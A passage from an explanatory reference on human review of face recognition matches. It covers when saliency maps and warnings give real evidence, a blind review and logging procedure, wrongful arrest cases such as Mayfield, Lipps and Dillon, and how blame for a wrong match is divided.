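where $\rho$ measures how alike one person's judgements are compared with those of different people. It is 0 if knowing who the reviewer is doesn't help to predict the answer, and 1 if each reviewer treats all wrong matches the same way.

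If $\rho$ is 0.1 and each reviewer judges 10 wrong matches, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 870 judgements of wrong matches instead of 460. This requires 88 reviewers per group with about 133 cases each, or 11,700 cases in total. Using a few reviewers for longer is far less efficient. Five reviewers who each judged 92 wrong matches would also supply 460 judgements, but these would be equivalent to only about 46 independent ones.

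A study can need fewer people if each reviewer uses all three screens, on different pairs, because reviewers are then compared with themselves. The drawback is that habits carry over from one screen to the next. Someone who has learned from the maps to check the ears may keep doing so without them, which would make the maps look less useful than they were.

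## When a reviewer may rely on an explanation

Reviewers already see scores, maps and written reasons next to matches, and they must decide how much weight to give them before anyone has run such a trial. A workable standard is that a reviewer can reasonably rely on an explanation when it gives evidence about whether this particular result is right.

Trusting the system is different from relying on its explanation. In the earlier passport example, the system wrongly matched one impostor for every 9.9 million correct matches, so accepting a match there is reasonable whatever the explanation looks like. The explanation itself is worth considering only if it helps distinguish the wrong match from the correct ones.

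Under this standard, reviewers are judged by what they could know at the time, not by how the case turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) draws the same distinction for reliance on AI advice in general. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the system when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

### Explanations that look equally convincing

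Let $E$ be what the reviewer sees, such as a map with strong colours on the nose and mouth. For matches that the system has already declared, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)}{P(\text{correct} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}{P(E \mid \text{correct})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})}$$

The fraction after the equals sign is a likelihood ratio, this time for a wrong match against a correct one. If $E$ is equally common in wrong and correct matches, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

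Suppose 50 of 1,000 declared matches are wrong, and a convincing map accompanies 90% of the wrong matches and 90% of the correct ones. Of the 900 matches with a convincing map, 45 are wrong, which is the same 5% as among all 1,000. A convincing map may therefore make the reviewer feel more certain without helping them tell whether the match is correct.

Explanations in other fields can also fail to help people override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice about as often with written explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

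Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a more general limit. They consider an ideal decision-maker who draws every possible conclusion from the available information. If $X$ is the system's input, $\hat{Y}$ its result and $Z$ an explanation computed from those two, then

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

where $R$ is the best average performance anyone could reach with the information listed. The explanation adds nothing. In a face match, $X$ is the two photographs, so a saliency map can't contain anything about who the people are that the photographs don't.

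Real reviewers are far from ideal, so a map could help by pointing them to something they would have missed. Another frame from the shop camera would help even the ideal decision-maker, because it adds information.

### A warning on 1,000 matches

Now suppose the system can show a warning, for example that a match depends mainly on glasses. The warning appears on 60% of the wrong matches and 10% of the correct ones. (These rates are invented.)

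| | Wrong matches | Correct matches | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| No warning | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| **All** | **50** | **950** | **5%** |

The warning appears on 60% of wrong matches and 10% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 6, so it raises the odds that a match is wrong from 1:19 to 6:19. This justifies a closer look at a flagged match but not rejecting it on the warning alone, because only about one flagged match in four is wrong. Among 1,000 matches with 50 errors, a reviewer who rejected every flagged match would remove 30 errors but introduce 95 by rejecting correct matches, raising the total to 115.

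The other danger is that reviewers will miss the 20 wrong matches that have no warning. Suppose reviewers would catch 79% of wrong matches by comparing the faces themselves, the rate that Edakoth and colleagues measured in their hardest band. Without any warnings, they would catch about 40 of the 50. If they compare only the flagged pairs and accept the rest without checking, they would catch 79% of 30, or about 24. In that case, a warning that meets the standard makes the review worse, because reviewers treat the absence of a warning as clearance.

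The value of a warning also depends on how common errors are. If warnings flag 60% of wrong matches and 10% of correct ones, and only one declared match in 1,000 is wrong, about one warning in 170 flags a wrong match. A deployer has to measure both rates on its own system's matches to calculate a warning's likelihood ratio.

### Differences a reviewer can see and check

Before a reviewer can rely on an explanation, it may need to look different when the system is wrong, make claims the reviewer can check, describe the system's computation faithfully, or concern a case within the range the developer tested. The reviewer may also need skill, time and the authority to reject a match.

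A reviewer may rely on an explanation only if explanations of wrong matches look different from explanations of correct ones. If they look the same, the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule the explanation should not change the reviewer's belief that the match is correct. A map that highlights glasses on both faces can meet this requirement, but maps of lookalikes often don't. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) describes a false match in which the map gave relatively high importance to the eyes and mouth, which are also prominent in maps of correct matches.

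A deployer could easily check for a visible difference between explanations of correct and wrong matches by showing reviewers the explanations without the photographs and asking which ones belong to wrong matches. Guo and colleagues use a similar measure, calculating the best performance possible with the explanation alone. In a medical task based on chest X-rays, showing similar example cases was more informative by this measure than marking influential features, but every type of explanation was much less informative than the patient's own data. An explanation that fails such a test might still help a reviewer who has the photographs by showing where to look.

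Fok and Weld argue that the most important thing about an explanation is whether the reviewer can use it to check the system's answer. They reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks, none of them face matching, and judged whether the explanation in each let people verify the answer. In all five tasks where it did, people and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they clearly did not. In the remaining three they did, but the explanation may not have been the cause. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

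Two later experiments on text fit the pattern. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that people found a chatbot's incorrect claims less believable when the claims came with citations linked to the underlying analysis than when they came with computer code.

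A checkable explanation can usually justify rejecting a face match much more easily than accepting one. Fok and Weld illustrate this kind of one-way check with a maze, where a valid path proves that a solution exists but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. With faces, a clear difference in ear shape can show that a match is wrong, provided that angle, injury or image quality can't account for it. No similarity can show that a match is right, because a lookalike may share it.

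Fok and Weld point out that a system can be right for the wrong reason, so a reviewer who confirms a flaw in the system's reasoning still doesn't know whether the match is wrong. If a match depends on glasses, the two photographs may still show the same person, as in the 95 correct matches with a warning. The reviewer has to ignore the glasses and compare the rest of the faces.

### The four principles and the tested range

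In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics and Facial Forensic Algorithms*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) of NIST propose four requirements for explainable AI systems.

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for every decision |
| Interpretable | Users understand the explanation and can complete their tasks with it |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation describes how the system reached its result |
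| Knowledge limits | The system decides only under conditions for which developers designed and tested it |

The explanation principle alone doesn't require the evidence to be correct or even make sense. The interpretable principle allows explanations to vary by user. An officer deciding whether to bring someone in for questioning may need only a brief reason, while a detective who wants to make an arrest needs more.

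Phillips and Przybocki distinguish the accuracy of an explanation, which this reference calls faithfulness, from the accuracy of the decision. When a system is wrong, an accurate explanation describes how it reached the wrong decision, but doesn't have to reveal that the decision is wrong. A system could therefore explain every match understandably and accurately and still leave the reviewer with a likelihood ratio of 1.

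The knowledge limits principle comes closer to the standard because it concerns the case at hand. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a later NIST report, adds that the system should answer only when it is confident enough. For example, a program that identifies birds should decline to answer if the picture shows an apple, or if it shows a bird but is too blurred to identify the species. In face recognition, the equivalents might be a profile view submitted to a system built for frontal photographs, and a score very close to the threshold. Phillips and Przybocki suggest "no-decision ranges", which replace a single threshold with a band of scores where the system gives no answer.

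Deployers shouldn't count on a system to detect its own limits. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, lists the belief that it will among the flawed assumptions about human oversight. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may not refer the case to a person unless its developer has built in that function. A lookalike photographed from the front in good light is within the tested range and can get a high score, in which case a system that operates only within that range will still declare a match.

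The types of images used to test an explanation also limit what a reviewer can conclude from it. If a developer measured the 60% and 10% on mugshots, nobody knows how often the warning appears on stills from a shop camera. It might appear on most correct matches from those stills, because blurred images make glasses more prominent. For types of images that weren't tested, the reviewer should treat both the warning and its absence as weak evidence.

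### Skill, time and authority

Even an explanation with good evidence is useless to a reviewer who can't understand it or act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system. The face-matching examples are not from the paper.

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail in a review |
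|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | Police arrest the candidate despite the rejection |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and the options | A map highlights an ear, but the reviewer doesn't know how to compare ears |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | The reviewer can't stay attentive after hours of correct matches |
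| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | The reviewer wants to clear the queue |

An explanation mainly improves epistemic access. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three steps: the relevant information must be available, the person must notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person also needs the skill and authority to act, and some action must be practical in the situation.

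Losses at each step add up. In the example, the warning appears on 30 of the 50 wrong matches. If reviewers notice 80% of those warnings, interpret 75% of the ones they notice correctly, and feel free to reject the match in 90% of those cases, the number of wrong matches they stop is

$$50 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 \times 0.9 \approx 16$$

Improving the explanation affects only some of these factors. A deployer whose reviewers are afraid to reject matches may gain more by changing how it treats those reviewers.

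That fear can be reasonable. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they expect consequences if it turns out to be right. Sterz and colleagues add that someone who has to file a report after every override may let a wrong result stand because they have no good explanation for overriding it. They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A reject button that sends the case to a colleague who always accepts would also be a pseudo-option. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting results quickly.

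Reviewers need skill to rely on an explanation reasonably, and authority to correct a wrong match. If a map highlights an ear, a reviewer who can't compare ears gets no evidence from it, so relying on it is unreasonable. A reviewer without authority may have excellent evidence and reach the right conclusion, but the wrong match remains uncorrected.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which are expensive. For face matching, a checklist can establish that reviewers have a working reject button and enough time per case. To find out whether reviewers notice and understand a warning, testers have to give them wrong matches.

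### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Fok and Weld argue that, at least for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. People often solve a problem by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, but it is still useful if someone else can verify it. A list of every number in a large statistical model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check a result.

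People can be highly accurate at a task without being able to describe how they do it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues cite research in which people wrongly reported which facial features they had used to identify someone. If only faithful explanations counted, a deployer would have to disregard a skilled examiner who is right about a match but mistaken about how they recognised the face.

An independent second opinion can also expose an error without using any information about the first system, as GPT-4o's did for AdaFace's false matches. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) proposes using such disagreement deliberately by showing people a conflicting prediction with its own explanation. A faithful map can still leave the error hidden, as it did for the lookalikes that Lu and colleagues examined.

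The case for faithfulness is strongest when the system has used the wrong evidence. A reviewer who is told that a match depended on glasses has good reason to doubt it only if the system really used the glasses. If the explanation is wrong, the reviewer may doubt a correct match or overlook the problem in a false one. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues point out that face examiners could reach a wrong decision if a system gives them an inaccurate account of which parts of the face are useful. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may also help people learn over time what a system can and can't do.

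An explanation needs to be faithful when it makes a claim that the reviewer can't check in the photographs. For example, "The system relied on the glasses" is a claim about the system, so it is evidence only if the explanation is faithful. The reviewer can check "The ears have different shapes" by looking at the photographs, no matter where the claim came from.

Deployers should display the matching system's reasons separately from any text written by another model, and label that text as a second opinion. The second model must assess the match without access to the first system's result, because GPT-4o's answers supported most of AdaFace's false matches when it was given the score.

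### Accepting, rejecting or declaring a case inconclusive

A reviewer can weigh the three possible decisions by their expected costs. If $p$ is the probability that the match is wrong, these are

$$\text{accept: } p\,C_A \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)\,C_R \qquad \text{inconclusive: } C_I$$

where $C_A$ is the cost of accepting a wrong match, $C_R$ the cost of rejecting a correct one, and $C_I$ the cost of a further check, assuming that the check settles the question. With costs of 100, 10 and 5, the reviewer should accept when $p$ is below 5%, reject when it is above 50%, and declare the case inconclusive in between. In the earlier example, the flagged matches (24% wrong) go to a further check and the others (2.3%) are acceptable.

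The reviewer could also get a second opinion from another network that disagrees with 60% of the wrong matches and 10% of the correct ones, and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first warning.

| | Wrong matches | Correct matches | Share wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and disagreement | 18 | 9.5 | 65% | Reject |
| Only one of them | 24 | 171 | 12% | Inconclusive |
| Neither | 8 | 769.5 | 1% | Accept |

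Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, have a combined ratio of 6 × 6 = 36, which is enough to justify a rejection when neither signal would be enough alone. Real signals will overlap, because the same lookalike can fool both networks. If the two signals always appeared together, the second would add nothing, and 24% of the flagged matches would still be wrong.

The costs depend on what happens after the decision. If accepting a wrong match leads to an arrest and costs 1,000 instead of 100, the reviewer should accept only when $p$ is below 0.5%. None of the groups in the table qualifies, so even a match with no warning and no disagreement needs further investigation. In a border queue, a further check delays other travellers. If this raises the cost of the check above about 9, checking never has the lowest expected cost, and the reviewer should accept or reject the match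 without it.

Few deployers will have measured these rates. A reviewer without them can still apply the same reasoning:

1. Reject the match if the photographs show a difference that age, pose, lighting, image quality or a change in appearance can't explain, and the reviewer has the skill to judge it.
2. Accept it if the reviewer's own comparison supports it, the images are within the tested range, no warning remains unresolved, and the remaining risk is low enough for what will happen next. A convincing explanation is not a reason to accept, since lookalikes can get one too.
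3. Declare every other case inconclusive, including those where the images are too poor, the only reasons offered are uncheckable, or the reviewer lacks the time or skill to decide.

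## Carrying out a review and correcting a wrong match

The procedure below gives reviewers an order for applying these rules. They examine the photographs first, then the system's answer, and finally evidence from outside the images. Experiments support some steps, such as the blind first judgement, while others are based on professional standards and past mistakes. No published trial appears to have tested the whole sequence. The procedure is too slow for a border queue but suits police searches and fraud investigations, where a wrong match can put someone in jail.

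### Before the reviewer sees the system's answer

The person who runs the search should remove the scores and shuffle the candidates before passing them on. The reviewer then opens only the search photograph and notes which features it shows clearly enough to compare. If there are too few, the review ends and the result is inconclusive.

Fingerprint examiners call this stage "analysis", the first part of ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation, verification). The *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* from OSAC, a NIST-run organisation that drafts forensic standards, also cites ACE-V. Examining the poorer image first stops the reviewer from "finding" a feature in it that they have just seen in the clearer one. The reviewer should work from the original file, not a sharpened copy.

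Next, the reviewer looks at each candidate and records a first judgement and how certain they are. The entry should then be locked so that nobody can change it after seeing the score.

The slow comparison begins only after that. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a body of practitioners, wrote a list of facial features that became an international standard. The current version is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis* (2026). It divides the face into components and lists the characteristics of each, with descriptors for those characteristics. For example, the ear is a component, its lobe is a characteristic, and "attached" is a descriptor. The reviewer marks each feature as similar, different or impossible to compare.

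ASTM International states that reviewers "shall" use the listed features when the images show them, so a reviewer can't write down five similarities and leave out an ear that doesn't fit. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for ASTM E3149-18* adds that people use the list to varying degrees at three levels of work. Assessors make quick checks at places such as borders, reviewers check candidates for use as leads, and examiners make the detailed comparisons presented in court.

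ASTM International's *New Guide for Facial Comparison* does not cover face recognition algorithms, the subject that most concerns a reviewer of automated matches. It also excludes requirements for training, documentation and reporting. A deployer therefore has to write its own rules on when a reviewer may view the score and what goes into the log.

### Opening the score and testing the differences

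The reviewer now opens the score, the rank and any map or written reasons. If these change the reviewer's mind, the reviewer should log a reason that someone else can check in the photographs, not just a system score such as 98%.

The reviewer then returns to each difference and considers whether it rules out the match. OSAC's *Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults* is a proposed standard for this step. It describes how stable each feature on the ASTM list is, so a reviewer can judge whether a difference could have arisen in one person over time. It covers only adults, because children's faces change too fast. Other documents cover the effects of cameras and lighting.

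A reviewer can explain away almost any single difference, so they should also count how many explanations the match needs. Suppose three unrelated features differ. If two photographs of the same person would show each difference one time in five, they would show all three one time in 125. If photographs of two similar-looking people would show each difference half the time, they would show all three one time in eight. The likelihood ratio is (1/125) / (1/8), or about 1/16, which is substantial evidence against the match even though no single difference is decisive.

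### A second reviewer who knows nothing

The second reviewer repeats the work without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion or the system's score. The deployer also has to mix in cases that the first reviewer rejected, so that the second reviewer cannot infer the first reviewer's conclusion from being sent a case.

The rates from Edakoth and colleagues give an idea of what a second opinion is worth. Their untrained reviewers accepted 67% of mated pairs and 21% of the hardest false matches. If two such reviewers make unrelated mistakes, their answers combine as follows:

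| Answers | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Likelihood ratio for a correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "same" | 45% | 4% | 10 |
| They disagree | 44% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Both say "different" | 11% | 62% | 0.17 |

When two reviewers agree on "same", the odds that the images show the same person rise tenfold, compared with about threefold for a single reviewer. A disagreement barely changes the odds, so it should lead to a third examiner or an inconclusive result. Letting the more senior reviewer decide would lose the benefit of the blind review. The 4% chance that a lookalike fools both reviewers is a best case, because a lookalike who fools one is more likely to fool the other. If both always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 21%.

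### Evidence that does not come from the face

A match that already rests on likeness gains little from more photographs of the candidate or from a witness who picks the candidate out of a line-up. Bank purchases, phone locations, work records and height are better evidence. Before an arrest, investigators should look for records that could clear the candidate as well as records that support the match.

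The reviewer, or the investigator who takes over the case, can then accept the match, reject it or declare it inconclusive by the rules already described. The log needs an entry at each step:

| Step | What to log |
|---|---|
| Image quality | The original file, any edits, and the features clear enough to compare |
| First judgement | The answer, the certainty, the time, and what the reviewer already knew |
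| Feature comparison | Each listed feature as similar, different or impossible to compare |
| Score and explanation | The software and version, the database, the threshold, the score, the rank, and the map or text; any change of answer and its reason |
| Differences | Each difference, its proposed cause, and what in the images supports that cause |
| Second review | The second answer, and confirmation that the reviewer saw neither the score nor the first answer |
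| Other evidence | Every record consulted, including those that pointed away from the candidate |
| Decision | The conclusion, who made it, and everyone who received it |

The log should also include searches that return no match. If an officer finds no match in one database and tries four more, the chance of a false match grows with each search, and a detective who sees only the final result can't take that into account.

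### Withdrawing a match

When a match turns out to be wrong, the first step is to help the person it affected. Police should release a detainee and cancel the warrant at once, and a border agency should admit a traveller it turned away. Neither needs to know why the error happened before acting.

The deployer then marks the match as withdrawn and tells everyone the log lists as a recipient. In a police case, that may include detectives, prosecutors, the court, the jail and other forces. Each should confirm that it has corrected its own copy, because a cancelled warrant still listed as active in another agency's computer can lead to a second arrest. The person should also get a written statement that they are no longer a suspect. Dropped charges aren't enough to show this, since prosecutors also drop charges against guilty people.

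Fixing the record is hard because a wrong match can leave behind photographs that can cause further errors. A wrongful arrest produces a mugshot, and many police forces include mugshots in their face searches. Unless someone removes it, the wrongly arrested person becomes a possible candidate in every later search, with a recent, well-lit photograph. If staff filed the offender's picture under the wrong name, future pictures of the offender will also match that name.

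Finally, the reviewer's organisation should study the error and report it to the developer, with the score, the threshold, the software version and, if the law allows, the two images. The developer can add the image pair to its tests. The organisation can recheck other matches that had similar scores or came from the same reviewer, and return to the original candidate list, since the offender is still unidentified. Deleting the whole file would make this follow-up impossible, so an organisation that has to expunge a record needs to agree with the court on what it may keep in anonymous form.

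### Brandon Mayfield

After bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingermark on a plastic bag containing detonators and sent the FBI a digital copy. The US Justice Department's Inspector General reconstructed what followed in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

The FBI's search returned 20 candidates, and Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth. An examiner decided that the mark was Mayfield's. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed, but both already knew the first examiner's conclusion when they checked it.

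As many as ten points in the two prints corresponded closely. The Inspector General found that the examiners then began to see more features in the unclear mark because Mayfield's print had them. Analysing the mark first should prevent this mistake. The examiners also relied on details too fine for the image to show reliably. One part of the mark didn't fit Mayfield's print at all, and they attributed it to a separate touch. The Inspector General thought this theory required an extraordinary set of coincidences.

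On 13 April, Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI also had no record of Mayfield travelling to Spain, but it sent an examiner to Madrid to defend the match. Agents arrested Mayfield as a material witness on 6 May. An independent expert appointed by the court also confirmed the identification on 19 May, the same day Spanish police announced that the mark belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left custody on 20 May, after two weeks, and four days later the FBI withdrew the identification and apologised.

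The Inspector General concluded that the examiners were probably less willing to reconsider the match because Mayfield is a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. The Inspector General did not think that Mayfield's religion had caused the original error, since the examiners didn't know about it then.

Mayfield's litigation is over. The government paid him $2 million and formally apologised in 2006. He separately challenged the surveillance law that agents had used against him and won in 2007, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2009 because he lacked standing to sue.

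### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, someone with a fake US Army identity card took thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. According to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, charging documents state that Fargo police used face recognition to identify the woman in the surveillance video as Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee.

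Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, a news aggregator's summary of the records, reports that a detective checked the match against Lipps's social media and driving licence photograph. If Lipps looks like the woman in the video, she will look like her in those pictures too. The check could therefore have caught a wrong match caused by one bad photograph, but not one caused by a close resemblance.

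US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, and nobody interviewed her properly until 19 December, 158 days after the arrest. Gall (2026) reports in *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error* that her lawyer cleared her with existing bank records, which showed purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, more than 1,200 miles from Fargo. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. According to her fundraising page, quoted by A&E, clearing her took a five-minute conversation with a detective.

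Fargo police at first maintained that they had used the right safeguards. In March 2026, eight months after the arrest, the chief discovered that the match had come from a nearby department's AI software and not, as he had thought, from a state database, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A log that named the software and the database would have quickly shown where the match came from.

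The correction is also incomplete. The chief apologised to the community but not to Lipps, citing the open investigation. Her lawyer said she had asked for a specific statement that she had no part in the fraud and had not received one (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Fargo's interim chief later told A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department had adopted a formal face recognition policy.

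Lipps sued the city and the detective in federal court on 15 September 2026. Her five claims include malicious prosecution and violation of her civil rights. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she is seeking $10 million. By 2 December, the city had asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

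### The Jacksonville arrests

Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, became a suspect in 2023 after someone tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Face recognition software matched an image of that person to Dillon's photograph. *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (Waagmeester, 2026) puts the arrest eight months after the match, which fits the August 2024 date in ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*.

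Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), the match was the key evidence they used against this alibi. It would have been more sensible to use the alibi to test the match. Police had eight months to find out where he had been, so they can't blame a lack of time.

The authorities later cleared Dillon. He sued on 10 June 2026 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). He argues in the complaint that police let the software "stand in for an investigation". The defendants include the Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, according to Minor (2026) in *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition*.

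In a second case, the error outlasted the prosecution. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the wrongful arrest of a 38-year-old man, called Nick in the article, by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained. Someone therefore needs to check after such an order that every copy of the record is gone.

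### New York's missing second look

*Facial Recognition*, the public guidance of New York's police department (NYPD), describes a review procedure in which trained investigators visually analyse possible matches. It also says that nobody has ever been arrested solely on the basis of a search, but this would still be true if police had arrested someone after a witness picked the software's candidate out of a line-up.

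The case of Trevis Williams suggests that this assurance can mean little. Police arrested Williams in April 2025 after a face recognition search in a public lewdness case. The suspect was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody, and his lawyer says that prosecutors continued after the defence offered evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026) adds that the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, counts seven such wrongful arrests in five years.

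That article also covers a 17 November 2026 report by the city's inspector general for the NYPD. The inspector general found that the department largely complies with the local law on disclosing surveillance technology, but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition.

Department policy requires a colleague to review each match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a software vendor's summary of press reports on the findings, says that about 8,700 searches by the Intelligence Division had no supervisor's review. It calls this "about a third" but doesn't make clear whether that is a third of the division's searches or of the roughly 26,000 that the department's main face recognition unit ran in 2025. Nobody has published how many of the unreviewed matches were wrong.

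The Legal Aid Society (2025) had already accused a unit in the same division of producing matches after the main unit had found none, and of not documenting its searches properly. If the allegation is true, detectives could receive a match without learning that an earlier search had found nothing.

### Reviewing live alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia tested a live facial recognition system that compared passers-by with a list of wanted people, missing people and others of interest. The cameras were on or near a marked police vehicle, and the person matched was standing a few metres away. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 100 deployments between 22 June and 31 October 2026, with 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 122 arrests.

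Officers checked every alert before acting. They considered how alike the images were, the similarity score and conditions such as lighting, and could then speak to the person to confirm their identity. An alert alone was not grounds for arrest. A conversation or an identity card can show in a minute whether a match is right, which took Fargo police five months to establish.

The force counts nine incorrect alerts and reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine divided by all the faces scanned. That figure is useful to a passer-by, whose chance of setting off a wrong alert was about one in 153,000. An officer looking at an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, which was nine of 292, or 3.1% (about one in 32). An officer who took 0.00065% as the chance that the alert on the screen was wrong would underestimate that chance by a factor of nearly 5,000.

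The force reviews incorrect alerts after each deployment, and an internal evaluation is to follow. The force's published results don't separate the wrong alerts that officers recognised on screen from those they discovered only after stopping someone. Separating them would show how well the human check works, and with nine cases it would take an afternoon.

### Failures of explanation and failures to investigate

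A better explanation could have helped only where someone was using the system's result to reason about the evidence. The cases differ on this:

| Case | What a better explanation might have changed | What else could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mayfield | A warning that searches of huge databases turn up very close non-matches might have made examiners more careful | A blind second examination; serious attention to the Spanish result |
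| Dillon | A plain statement of how little a match proves might have stopped police from using it against his alibi | Checking where he had been |
| Lipps | Probably little, since a map of a lookalike mostly shows real similarities | An interview or her bank records, before the warrant |
| Williams | Nothing about the face was needed | Comparing his height with the suspect's |
| Unreviewed New York searches | Nothing, if no supervisor was there to read it | The review that policy already required |

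Mayfield is the only one of these cases in which several trained people are known to have compared the evidence closely and still got it wrong. It is also the hardest to fix with an explanation, because the examiners could already see the part of the mark that didn't fit. In the cases of Lipps, Dillon and Williams, the decisive evidence came from outside the images, so no saliency map would have shown it.

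Officers often ignore even the plain statement that might have helped Dillon. Police forces already describe matches as leads, yet *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), citing a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that officers routinely arrest the top candidate without investigating first. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for a ban on police use of face recognition, but the arrests in Fargo and Jacksonville fit his account. A deployer could instead have the software keep a candidate's name out of a warrant application until the log contains a blind second review and at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the face.

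## Assigning responsibility for a wrong match that passed review

A log can show who accepted a wrong match. It is harder to settle whether that person was responsible, because "responsible" can mean that someone caused the error, is to blame for it, has to explain it or has to pay for it, and each meaning can apply to a different person.

Someone causes an error if it would not have happened without their actions. A reviewer who accepts a false match therefore helps to cause the arrest that follows, even if nobody could have told the two faces apart. Blame requires more than causing the error. Sterz and colleagues hold only someone who meets three of the four conditions they set for effective oversight morally responsible: power over the outcome, enough knowledge and self-control.

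*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) separates blame from answerability. A person is answerable if others can fairly ask for their reasons, whether or not anger or punishment would also be fair. A person can also have a duty to pay compensation without being to blame. Some laws make the registered keeper of a car compensate the people it injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong.

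### One false match and four parties

In this invented case, a police force uses software to compare a shop camera's image of a thief with its mugshots, and the software wrongly matches it to an electrician who had nothing to do with the theft. The reviewer sees a saliency map with strong colours on the nose and mouth, and a sentence stating that the centre of the face agrees closely. Maps of correct matches look the same. The supervisor expects 120 decisions an hour, or one every 30 seconds. The reviewer accepts the match, which is enough for an arrest under the force's rules. Officers hold the electrician overnight, and he loses a job worth €2,000.

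Afterwards the force mixes the same pair of photographs into the ordinary work of colleagues who have not heard about the case.

| Conditions | Colleagues who accept the match |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds, with the explanation | 34 of 40 |
| 30 seconds, without the explanation | 34 of 40 |
| Three minutes, without the explanation | 12 of 40 |

The reviewer did what 85% of colleagues do under the same conditions. That alone is not an excuse, since a whole team can be careless, but most of the same team catch the error when they have three minutes. The explanation made no difference. A fair assignment might look like this:

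| | Part in causing the arrest | Blame | Has to explain | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built the software that matched the faces | Little, if it disclosed the error rates and never claimed that the map exposes errors | How it tested the software and the map | Only if the product was defective |
| Deployer | Allowed arrests on an accepted match | Most | Why it allowed them, and why it never tested the explanation | The electrician's losses |
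| Supervisor | Set the 30-second limit | Some, if more time was possible | Why the limit was so short | Nothing |
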